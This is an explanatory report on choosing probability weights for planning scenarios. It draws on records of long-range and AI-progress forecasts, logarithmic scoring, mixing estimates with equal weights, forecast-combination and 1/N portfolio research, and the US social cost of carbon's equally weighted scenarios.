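The samples are tiny. The five positive nuclear outcomes at 25 years came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both the 1988 and 1997 questions. The experts' lead is statistically significant on a standard test, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases. A forecaster who was right about Pakistan at ten years was probably right about it at 25 too, so the evidence amounts to far fewer than 126 independent cases.

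The answer scale was also coarse. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero any probability that seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding to zero has little effect on the Brier score, but it matters for the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. The many zeros also make the good calibration less informative for a planner, because the calibration figure mostly reflects countries that nobody expected to change. Scenario weights tend to be between 10% and 60%, where this study has far fewer forecasts.

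Forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute, which probably made them less accurate than they could have been. But they were helped by having what Tetlock and colleagues call "easy questions in a placid period of history". The experts kept their lead when the researchers looked only at the three countries that did go nuclear, or added hard cases such as Iran. This partly answers the objection that anyone who read a newspaper could rule out Sweden and Brazil, but it can't show that experts would do as well in a less placid period.

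The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and non-experts gave it 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. We can't tell from one outcome whether 5% was the better estimate.

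Even a 25-year test of forecasts is too short for a power line that will stand for half a century. The 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, periods that end in 2047 and 2097. The two groups' estimates had converged by the 50-year horizon, at 29% and 30%, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't have helped anyone choose between them. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it, which suggests that border forecasts become no better than a constant 50% soon after 50 years. This is a rough guess because the curve was fitted to only three horizons.

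### Other long-range records

Tetlock's earlier study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), mostly covered questions that resolved within one to five years. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and also had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. These subjects are closer to ordinary planning than nuclear proliferation is, and they were hard to forecast even over a shorter horizon.

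People often cite that study as evidence that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines to chance after about five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the figures and found that accuracy had fallen less far towards chance than he had assumed. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He also searched for older forecasts to score, but concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

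Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, because the sources didn't cover that exact year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so calibration could seldom be measured, and usually nobody had recorded what a simple extrapolation would have predicted. Many forecasts were made with no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Even when one method did better than another, researchers could seldom explain why.

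Two of Muehlhauser's precise examples look more accurate when judged by the level they predicted than by the change. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was less than 4% too high, but it overstated the growth since 1975 by about a tenth. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the actual figure was about 370. That forecast was also about 3% too high, but the concentration had been about 327 in 1972, so it overstated the increase by about a quarter.

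Someone deciding whether to build a power line cares mostly about the increase in demand, because existing lines already serve existing demand. A 25-year forecast could come very close to total demand and still be badly wrong about the increase. Two examples are too few to establish a track record, and neither forecast came with a probability. They suggest that slow-moving totals can be predictable over decades, but not that anyone could have put calibrated weights on high and low growth.

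### Forecasts of AI and energy technology

Nuclear status and borders change rarely. AI changes so fast that forecasters have already been able to compare many of their forecasts with results.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute reported the forecasters' scores on the first 38 of 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 concerned AI milestones: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY), and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

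| Outcome that happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, superforecasters average a Brier score of 0.82 and experts 0.58. A planner who knew nothing about AI and said 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. This comparison exaggerates the case for equal weights, because these were the most surprising results and all four errors went the same way. But it shows that a low probability from an excellent forecaster can be much less accurate than an uninformed 50%.

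Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about energy, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Forecasts of how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air were at least 30 times too high. A planner therefore can't correct technology forecasts by assuming that progress will be faster than forecasters expect. These errors matter for electricity scenarios such as Hydrogen Superpower, from Australia's 2022 plan.

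Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat "the current trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions involved rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules.

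Accurate short-range forecasters in the tournament did not agree about long-range risks. Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the dangers by 2100, so a planner can't yet use it to decide whose long-range weights to adopt. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. The superforecasters had the largest errors, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

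### AI forecasts since 2025

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

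Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy were more accurate than forecasts of what AI can do. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. For a planner, this difference matters more than whether forecasters are generally too cautious. Scenarios about what AI can do need separate weights from scenarios about how many people it puts out of work, because the first may arrive long before the second.

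The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Computers have checked every step of the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

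These results also show a weakness in forecasting scores. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a round of the expert panel's survey, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. But under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, at least two years after publication. One superforecaster, interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027. Since no solution appeared before the end of 2025, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. The experts will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though the event had already happened in any sense a planner would care about. Planners should therefore check what the questions counted as success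 before relying on a forecaster's record.

The panel has since raised its expectations. In April and May 2026, panellists judged how important AI would be by 2040, a question they had first answered nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, as the most likely outcome. In 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

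Some of the panel's short-range forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. Panellists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected by December had happened by May.

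AI is now also a strong forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a continuing test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this success fades on other kinds. These include conditional questions, such as how likely high demand is if capital costs turn out low, and scenario planners need answers to many of them. AI systems can produce scenario weights cheaply, but they are too new to have a ten-year record.

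### When to depart from equal weights

The evidence supports replacing equal weights with a base rate or trend when it would have been more accurate in comparable past cases. It then supports adjusting that base rate or trend only as far as forecasters have beaten it on the same kind of question at the same horizon.

| Kind of question | Horizon | Weights the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rare changes that specialists have predicted well, such as new nuclear powers | 10 to 25 years | Base rate, with large adjustments based on the specialists' average |
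| Rare changes that specialists predict no better than others, such as border changes | 5 to 10 years | Base rate, with moderate adjustments based on a group's average |
| The same | 25 years | Base rate, with small adjustments |
| Changes of leader, policy or economic conditions | 1 to 5 years | Base rate, with little adjustment |
| What AI will be able to do | 1 to 3 years | Recent trend, with substantial weight on both faster and slower progress |
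| Any of these | More than 25 years | No weights have been tested here, so use unequal ones only as assumptions to vary |

The row for AI needs the most judgement. On the four tournament questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that happened. That is a good reason not to let a panel reduce a rapid-progress scenario to a few per cent, and to re-estimate the weights at least once a year. It doesn't justify giving slow, medium and fast progress a third each, because doing so would ignore an obvious trend.

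A planner should apply the table to each part of a scenario separately. In the regulator's example, total demand changes fairly slowly and has a long history, so the company can look up how often it grew quickly over past periods of the same length. The future cost of power stations is harder to judge because it depends partly on technology, and the hydrogen forecasts were far off after only two years.

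If the company trusts its estimates of how likely high demand is at each level of cost, but has no good evidence about cost and gives low and high costs 50% each, the demand-side option ranks first at $1.6m and generation loses $1.2m. Generation ranks first only if the probability of low costs is above about 64%, and the regulator's figure is 65%. Even the well-calibrated forecasters in the 25-year study were typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and many easy forecasts of zero helped keep that error down. A good cost trend could justify thinking low costs more likely than high ones, but no record here suggests that anyone can tell 65% from 63% decades in advance.

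## Testing estimated weights against equal weights

Estimated weights are useful if they are closer to the true probabilities than equal weights are, even if they are off by more than two percentage points. The logarithmic score defines "closer" exactly and shows how wrong a planner's estimates can be before equal weights would have served her better.

### Scoring a set of weights

The logarithmic score depends only on the weight a planner gave to the scenario that happened. If that weight was q, her penalty is −ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.69 for a weight of 50%, 2.30 for 10%, 4.61 for 1% and infinite for zero. These penalties are measured in nats. Base-2 logarithms give penalties in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, leave out the minus sign and treat the score as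 a reward, but most recent work uses penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a planner believes that three scenarios have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and her score is the weight she gave to the scenario that happens. Honest weights score 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average, but putting 100% on the most likely scenario scores 0.50, so she can expect a higher score by exaggerating.

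Now suppose the true probabilities of K scenarios are p₁ to p_K, and the planner uses the weights q₁ to q_K. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would pay some penalty, because she still wouldn't know which scenario was coming. The extra penalty a planner should expect for using q instead of p is

D(p, q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance in Suleymanov's model of reported beliefs. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For equal weights, every q is 1/K and the formula becomes

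D(p, equal) = ln K − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K). Equal weights cost nothing if the scenarios really are equally likely, and they cost more as the true probabilities become more lopsided.

Estimated weights beat equal weights when D(p, q) is smaller than D(p, equal). Subtracting one from the other leaves a simpler condition:

p₁ ln(Kq₁) + … + p_K ln(Kq_K) > 0.

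Kq is the planner's weight as a multiple of the equal share. When a scenario happens, she gains ln 2 over equal weights if she gave it twice the equal share, and loses ln 2 if she gave it half. Her weights are better than equal ones if the gains exceed the losses on average.

Here are four sets of weights for three scenarios whose true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Weights | Expected extra penalty (nats) |
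|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (correct) | 0 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% (mildly wrong) | 0.021 |
| A third each | 0.069 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% (overconfident) | 0.563 |

The mildly wrong weights overstate the favourite by ten points, but their loss is still less than a third of the loss from equal weights. The overconfident weights rank the scenarios correctly, but their loss is eight times that of equal weights. Most of that loss comes from the two scenarios the planner nearly ruled out, because one or the other happens half the time.

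The planner has a lot of room for error between those two cases. If she splits the remaining weight between the second and third scenarios in the correct ratio of 3 to 2, she can give the favourite anything from about 32% to 68% and still do better than equal weights.

Nobody knows p for a real set of scenarios, so a planner can't check this condition directly, but she can check a forecaster's record. For each resolved question, she multiplies the weight the forecaster gave to what happened by the number of possible answers, then takes the logarithm. If the average of these logarithms is above zero, the forecaster has beaten equal weights so far.

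### What equal weights guarantee

Equal weights on K scenarios give a penalty of ln K whichever one occurs, which is 1.10 nats for three scenarios and 1.39 nats, or exactly 2 bits, for four. Because entropy can't be negative, the expected extra penalty can't exceed ln K, and it reaches ln K only if one scenario was certain. Estimated weights have no such limit. This limit quantifies Williamson's worst-case argument for equal probabilities.

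The guarantee can also be stated in terms of money, using a result from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Suppose a gambler divides all her money among K outcomes, collects on the one that happens and reinvests everything in the next round. Kelly showed that her money grows fastest in the long run if she divides it in proportion to the true probabilities, p. This holds even if the odds don't match those probabilities, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. If she divides her money according to q instead, its growth rate falls by D(p, q).

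With true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, fair odds return $2, $3.33 and $5 per dollar bet. A gambler who spreads $90 equally gets back $60, $100 or $150. That is a third of the $180, $300 or $450 she would have received by betting everything on the winner. At any odds, someone who spreads her money equally over K outcomes gets 1/K of what the best single bet would have returned, because she always has 1/K of her money on the winner. A gambler using the overconfident weights would bet only $1.80 on the third outcome and get back $9 if it happened. Over many rounds at fair odds, a gambler loses about 7% of her money per round by spreading it equally and about 43% by using the overconfident weights.

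The limit of ln K rules out a very large expected extra penalty, but a planner with tolerable estimates was unlikely to face one anyway. Even the overconfident weights in the table have an expected extra penalty of only 0.563, about half of ln 3.

Equal weights are also the safest choice only for a planner who knows nothing about the probabilities. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that, under very general conditions, the weights with the smallest worst-case expected penalty are the most evenly spread ones that fit what the planner knows. If the company in the regulator's example were sure only that low costs with high demand had a probability of at least 40%, its safest weights would be 40% for that scenario and 20% for each of the other three.

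### Mixing estimates with equal weights

A planner can keep most of the information in her estimates and still cap the penalty by mixing in a share m of equal weights:

mixed weight = (1 − m) × estimated weight + m/K.

No scenario's weight can then fall below m/K, so the penalty can't exceed ln(K/m). With three scenarios and m = 20%, the maximum is 2.71 nats. Mixing can also raise the penalty, but by at most −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats, because each mixed weight is at least 80% of the estimate.

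| Estimated weights | No mixing | 20% equal weights | 50% equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (correct) | 0 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.563 | 0.199 | 0.032 |

Mixing in equal weights adds very little to a perfect forecaster's loss and greatly reduces an overconfident forecaster's. With 50% equal weights, even the 90-8-2 forecaster's loss is less than half the 0.069 loss from equal weights alone.

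To choose m, a planner can try values of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on against the forecaster's resolved questions and keep the one that gives the lowest total penalty. Suppose a forecaster gave 90%, 8% and 2% on each of 20 three-way questions, and her favourite happened 10 times, her second choice 6 times and her third choice 4 times. The best m is about 70%, which turns her weights into 50%, 26% and 24%. Their average penalty per question is only 0.007 nats higher than if she had given the actual frequencies. Her stated probabilities scored much worse than equal weights would have, but the planner could still learn a lot from her ranking of the scenarios.

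The record has to include all of the forecaster's questions. On the four AI milestones that surprised superforecasters most, the best m would have been 100%, but a planner who looked only at such surprises would pull every forecast too far towards equal weights. Twenty questions is also a short record, so the planner should be suspicious of a value of m that depends on two or three of them.

Economists face a similar shortage of data when they combine forecasts. In *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020) choose each forecaster's weight using the logarithmic score of past forecasts and a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. They tested this and related methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For eurozone inflation, their mixtures outperformed even the forecaster who turned out to be best. From the Great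 Recession onwards, the best settings tended to move probability from the middle of the forecasts to the extremes, which corrected for overconfidence.

A planner who regularly updates her scenario weights can move each one slightly toward an equal share every time. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2022) does this for a problem in which the best weights keep changing. Without this adjustment, a long run of evidence against a scenario can push its weight so close to zero that it takes years to recover when conditions change.

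Mixing estimates with equal weights can do harm when one scenario is a rare disaster. The AER allows companies to include high-impact, low-probability events as scenarios, each weighted by a reasonable estimate of its probability. If that estimate is 0.5% and there are four scenarios, mixing in 20% equal weights raises it to 5.4%, and the company could end up spending about eleven times as much on protection as it should. It would do better to mix its estimates with base rates. The method is the same, although the cap on the penalty is looser for scenarios with a low base rate.

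### How a small gain in information changes a decision

If AEMO's weights of 46%, 27% and 27% are exactly right, they improve on equal weights by only 0.05 bits. The weights in the regulator's example (10%, 25%, 45% and 20%) improve on equal weights by about 0.19 bits, less than a tenth of the 2 bits a planner would gain from knowing which of the four futures was coming. Yet using them instead of equal weights changes the choice from the demand-side option to generation.

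The size of the gain is a poor guide to whether the decision will change. Suppose the company learned that high capital costs with high demand had a probability of 70%, and each of the other futures 10%. The gain over equal weights would be 0.64 bits, more than three times as much as before, but the demand-side option would still come first. In the example from the guidelines for the national plan, the stated likelihoods of 15%, 50% and 35% give a gain of only 0.14 bits, but they change the top choice from package 3 to package 1. If the planner used AEMO's 27%, 46% and 27% instead, package 3 would stay first.

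Gneiting and Raftery describe a mathematical result that helps explain this. For a yes-or-no event, a proper score is an average over many possible decisions, each with its own probability threshold above which acting is worthwhile. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. But a real company faces one decision. In the regulator's example, the threshold is about 44% for the low-cost, high-demand future, according to the splitting check. New evidence matters to that decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

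Changing the decision may also be worth little. A company that used equal weights would choose the demand-side option and give up $0.3m if the stated probabilities are right. Using the stated probabilities would lead it to build generation, which would leave it $4.25m worse off than the demand-side option if the four futures are really equally likely. Because the second loss is much larger, a mix of 93% stated probabilities and 7% equal weights is enough to favor the demand-side option. A company would need to be extraordinarily confident in its 45% estimate to justify giving equal weights a smaller share.

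Kelly saw that the logarithm doesn't suit every gambler. He imagined one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, since a bad week doesn't shrink his stake for the next one. A company choosing a single project is more like this gambler than one who reinvests. It should judge its weights by the logarithmic score but compare the projects in dollars.

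Detecting gains this small takes a long record. If AEMO's weights were exactly right, planners would need about 240 independent sets of scenarios with the same weights before the average gain over equal weights was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. For the weights in the regulator's example, they would need about 57 sets. No electricity planner will ever have such a record, because a new national plan comes out only every two years.

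### Forecasters, shares and climate models

Defenders of equal weights often cite a large body of research in which simple averages do surprisingly well. The best-known finding is the forecast combination puzzle. If several models forecast inflation, a weighted average that favours the more accurate ones should beat a plain average, but in practice it often doesn't. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, traces the name to Stock and Watson in 2004 and the finding to much earlier studies.

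The usual explanation is that the best weights offer a small gain, and errors in estimating them use it up. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.6. The best weight on the first forecast is

(1.5 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.6) = 69%,

which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.877. A plain average gives 0.925, only about 5% worse. An analyst who had to estimate all three numbers from a few dozen observations could easily miss by more than that.

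Researchers still disagree about why estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights. *Forecast combinations* describes one analysis in which estimating the weights introduces bias and extra variance, and a later one in which, with enough data, almost all the variability comes from estimating the models rather than the weights. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that the puzzle arises partly because the standard tests can rarely tell two sets of weights apart. In one of their simulations, the best weights on two models were 25% and 75%, but the test detected their advantage over a 50-50 split less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. A study that finds no significant difference from equal weights may therefore have missed a real difference.

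Frazier and colleagues find that the puzzle disappears when analysts estimate the models and the weights in one step. This doesn't help a planner whose forecasts come from people, because she can't re-estimate the experts.

Estimated weights sometimes beat equal weights. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most other ways of combining weather forecasts, both in simulations and on real data. The runner-up method in the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 data series, combined nine models using weights learned from 42 features of each series. But in *The Simulacrum* (2026), a learned combination of two forecasting methods beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data. Learned weights seem to help most when there are many similar problems to learn from, which a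 planner with a single set of scenarios doesn't have.

Finance has an equivalent finding. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the 1/N rule, which puts equal amounts of money into each of N assets, with 14 models that choose the amounts from past returns. One was the standard method of trading off average return against risk, and the others were extensions of it, most designed to cope with estimation error. They tested the models on seven datasets, using returns that had played no part in the estimates. None of the 14 consistently beat 1/N on return per unit of risk, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required.

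Using figures for the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the standard method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The standard method requires an average return and a variance for every asset and a covariance for every pair, which makes 350 estimates for 25 assets. Small errors in these estimates greatly worsen the results because the method favours the assets that look best, which are often those with the luckiest past returns.

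Later researchers have disputed how much this proves. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes a reply that blamed the optimising models' poor results largely on a research design that put them at a disadvantage. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. The 1/N rule is a serious competitor, even if the original study made its rivals look worse than they are.

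Climate scientists have a similar debate about whether to weight all climate models equally. Weighting models by how well they reproduce the past can mislead, because a model can match past temperatures and still be wrong about how strongly the climate responds to more carbon dioxide. Equal weighting is also flawed, because research groups share code and several models may be closely related. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change moved away from equal weights for global temperature in its 2021 report because some of the newest models were warming too fast. It combined the model results with evidence from observed warming and separate estimates of the climate's sensitivity. General rankings of model quality had not persuaded the panel to abandon equal weights, but strong evidence of this specific error did.

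### Why this evidence doesn't make scenarios equally likely

These studies all give equal weights to forecasters, assets or models, not to rival futures. Two inflation forecasts estimate the same number. If one is too high and the other too low, their average can be closer to the truth than either, and this cancelling of errors is a large part of why plain averages work. Exactly one scenario in a partition happens, and the scenarios aren't estimates of anything, so averaging "high demand" with "low demand" doesn't cancel an error in either.

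An investor who follows the 1/N rule owns some of every asset and collects the return on each, but the company in the regulator's example can't collect a quarter of its benefits from each future. The weights in these studies also don't have to be valid probabilities. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), for example, combines forecasts of stock returns using optimal weights that can be negative to offset biased forecasts, whereas the probability of a future can't be negative.

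Giving every forecaster the same weight usually leaves the scenarios with different weights. The three experts counted equally, for example, and their average forecasts for the three scenarios were 43%, 40% and 17%. The combination puzzle is a good reason to average the experts' forecasts instead of trying to work out which expert is best, but it doesn't justify discarding those forecasts and giving each scenario a third.

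There is also a good argument for starting with equal weights on forecasters and then updating them. Lecture notes from Princeton University show that an investor who splits her money equally among N stocks and never trades always ends up with at least 1/N as much as if she had bought only the best one. Similarly, if a planner starts with equal weights on N forecasters and updates them by Bayes' rule as questions resolve, her total logarithmic penalty will never exceed the best forecaster's by more than ln N, however long the record gets. With ten forecasters and 100 questions, that is an average of at most 0.023 nats per question. An equal split over K scenarios has no such limit, because its penalty can exceed the best forecaster's by up to ln K on every question.

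The research does support modest weights. Stock-market data cover many decades of monthly returns, yet estimated weights still often fail to beat 1/N. A planner with four scenarios needs to estimate only three free numbers instead of 350, but she has no repeats of her decision to estimate them from. This lack of data is a strong reason to distrust a weight of 90%, and to pull most estimates part of the way towards a base rate, or towards equal shares if no base rate exists. AEMO's 46% is already so close to a third that pulling it closer would barely change its score.

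## When climate policy replaced equal weights with probabilities

For more than a decade, the US government valued climate damage using five equally weighted scenarios. Researchers then replaced the equal weights with probabilities, and published enough figures to estimate roughly how much this changed the result. The debate over whether to assign probabilities to such scenarios had begun earlier, with a set of emissions scenarios from the United Nations.

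### Emissions scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100, produced with six computer models. It declined to call any of them the most likely. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the scenario report.

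An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know whether the chance of four degrees of warming is one in three or one in a hundred. But emissions depend on what governments decide, so a probability for a future with strict climate policy is partly a forecast of the decision it is supposed to inform.

Some researchers used probabilities even though the panel had not provided any. Two weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic's article, climate modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming treated 35 of the panel's scenarios as equally likely because the panel had not ranked them. This gave more weight to a story about the future if modelling teams had produced more versions of it, which is another case of the partition problem.

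Later pathways also came without probabilities, and some users worked from only one. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Many studies used it as the default for a world without climate policy. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) write that analysts also sometimes treat the highest of the next generation of scenarios as "no policy" and a lower one as "likely policy", although the scenarios' creators had warned against reading probabilities into them. In *Comments and Discussion*, a response published with that paper, the economist Michael Greenstone still uses RCP8.5 alone to show how temperatures in Oslo and Accra will change by 2099.

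Rennert and colleagues asked experts for probabilities of future emissions. Emissions in RCP8.5's successor lay well above the 99th percentile of the resulting distribution until the middle of the next century. The experts allowed for future climate policy, so the pathway might still describe a world without any. But as a forecast it had less than a one-in-a-hundred chance, which makes it a poor central estimate, though a reasonable choice for a stress test.

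### Fifteen averages behind one dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. Analysts run a model of the economy and the climate over several centuries, then run it again with a small pulse of extra emissions. They convert the difference in damage into today's money and divide by the size of the pulse.

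US agencies need an estimate of the social cost of carbon dioxide because they must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces its official use to a 2008 court case over fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The court ruled that the government had no good reason to leave climate benefits out of its calculations. Agencies then began using different values, and in 2009 the government set up an interagency working group to agree on one.

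The group published its first estimates in 2010. It used three models (DICE, FUND and PAGE) and five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions. It ran each of the 15 combinations 10,000 times, with random draws for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and took a plain average of all 150,000 results. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) lists the 15 averages for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars and at a discount rate of 3%. The row and column averages here were calculated for this reference.

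| Scenario | DICE | FUND | PAGE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | 48 | 23 | 87 | 52.7 |
| MERGE Optimistic | 28 | 21 | 54 | 34.3 |
| MESSAGE | 40 | 18 | 72 | 43.3 |
| MiniCAM Base | 39 | 23 | 70 | 44.0 |
| Fifth scenario | 34 | 11 | 55 | 33.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 19.2 | 67.6 | **41.5** |

The working group behind the official social cost of carbon of $42 a ton took its five scenarios from an academic modelling exercise that gave them no probabilities. According to Rennert and colleagues, only one of the five included future climate policy. The group weighted them equally without giving a rationale, so nobody had to defend the implied 80% chance that the world would adopt no future climate policy.

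Suppose the group had instead given future climate policy a 50% chance. If the fifth scenario is the one with policy, it gets half the weight and the other four share the rest, so the average falls to $38.5. Certainty that policy was coming would lower the average only to $33.3.

The choice of models mattered much more. Dropping PAGE would have cut the figure to $28.5, which is lower than any set of scenario weights could produce with all three models included. PAGE's average is high because of rare disasters. Its median result, averaged over the five scenarios, is $26, compared with $34 for DICE, but in the IMAGE scenario 1% of PAGE's results are above $696. The working group's readers could easily have argued about the 80% and overlooked a larger disagreement in the table, over how bad an unlikely climate catastrophe would be.

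The group weighted the models equally and the scenarios equally. The case for equal weights is stronger for the models, because their errors may partly cancel, like those of competing inflation forecasts.

The group published a separate figure for each discount rate, $12 at 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%, rather than averaging over the rates. That seems right, because how much to value people in the distant future is partly an ethical choice, and we can't settle that choice by estimating probabilities.

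### Weighting experts by their test scores

In 2017 the National Academies advised the government to replace the five scenarios with probability distributions. Statistical models, checked by experts, would supply the ranges for economic growth and population. Experts would estimate future emissions directly, considering how likely new climate policies were. For at least some steps of the calculation, the Academies also preferred a single shared module to an average of several models, because a single module's assumptions are easier to see.

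In March 2017, soon after the advice came out, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, carried out much of the advice instead, and Rennert and colleagues' paper describes the result.

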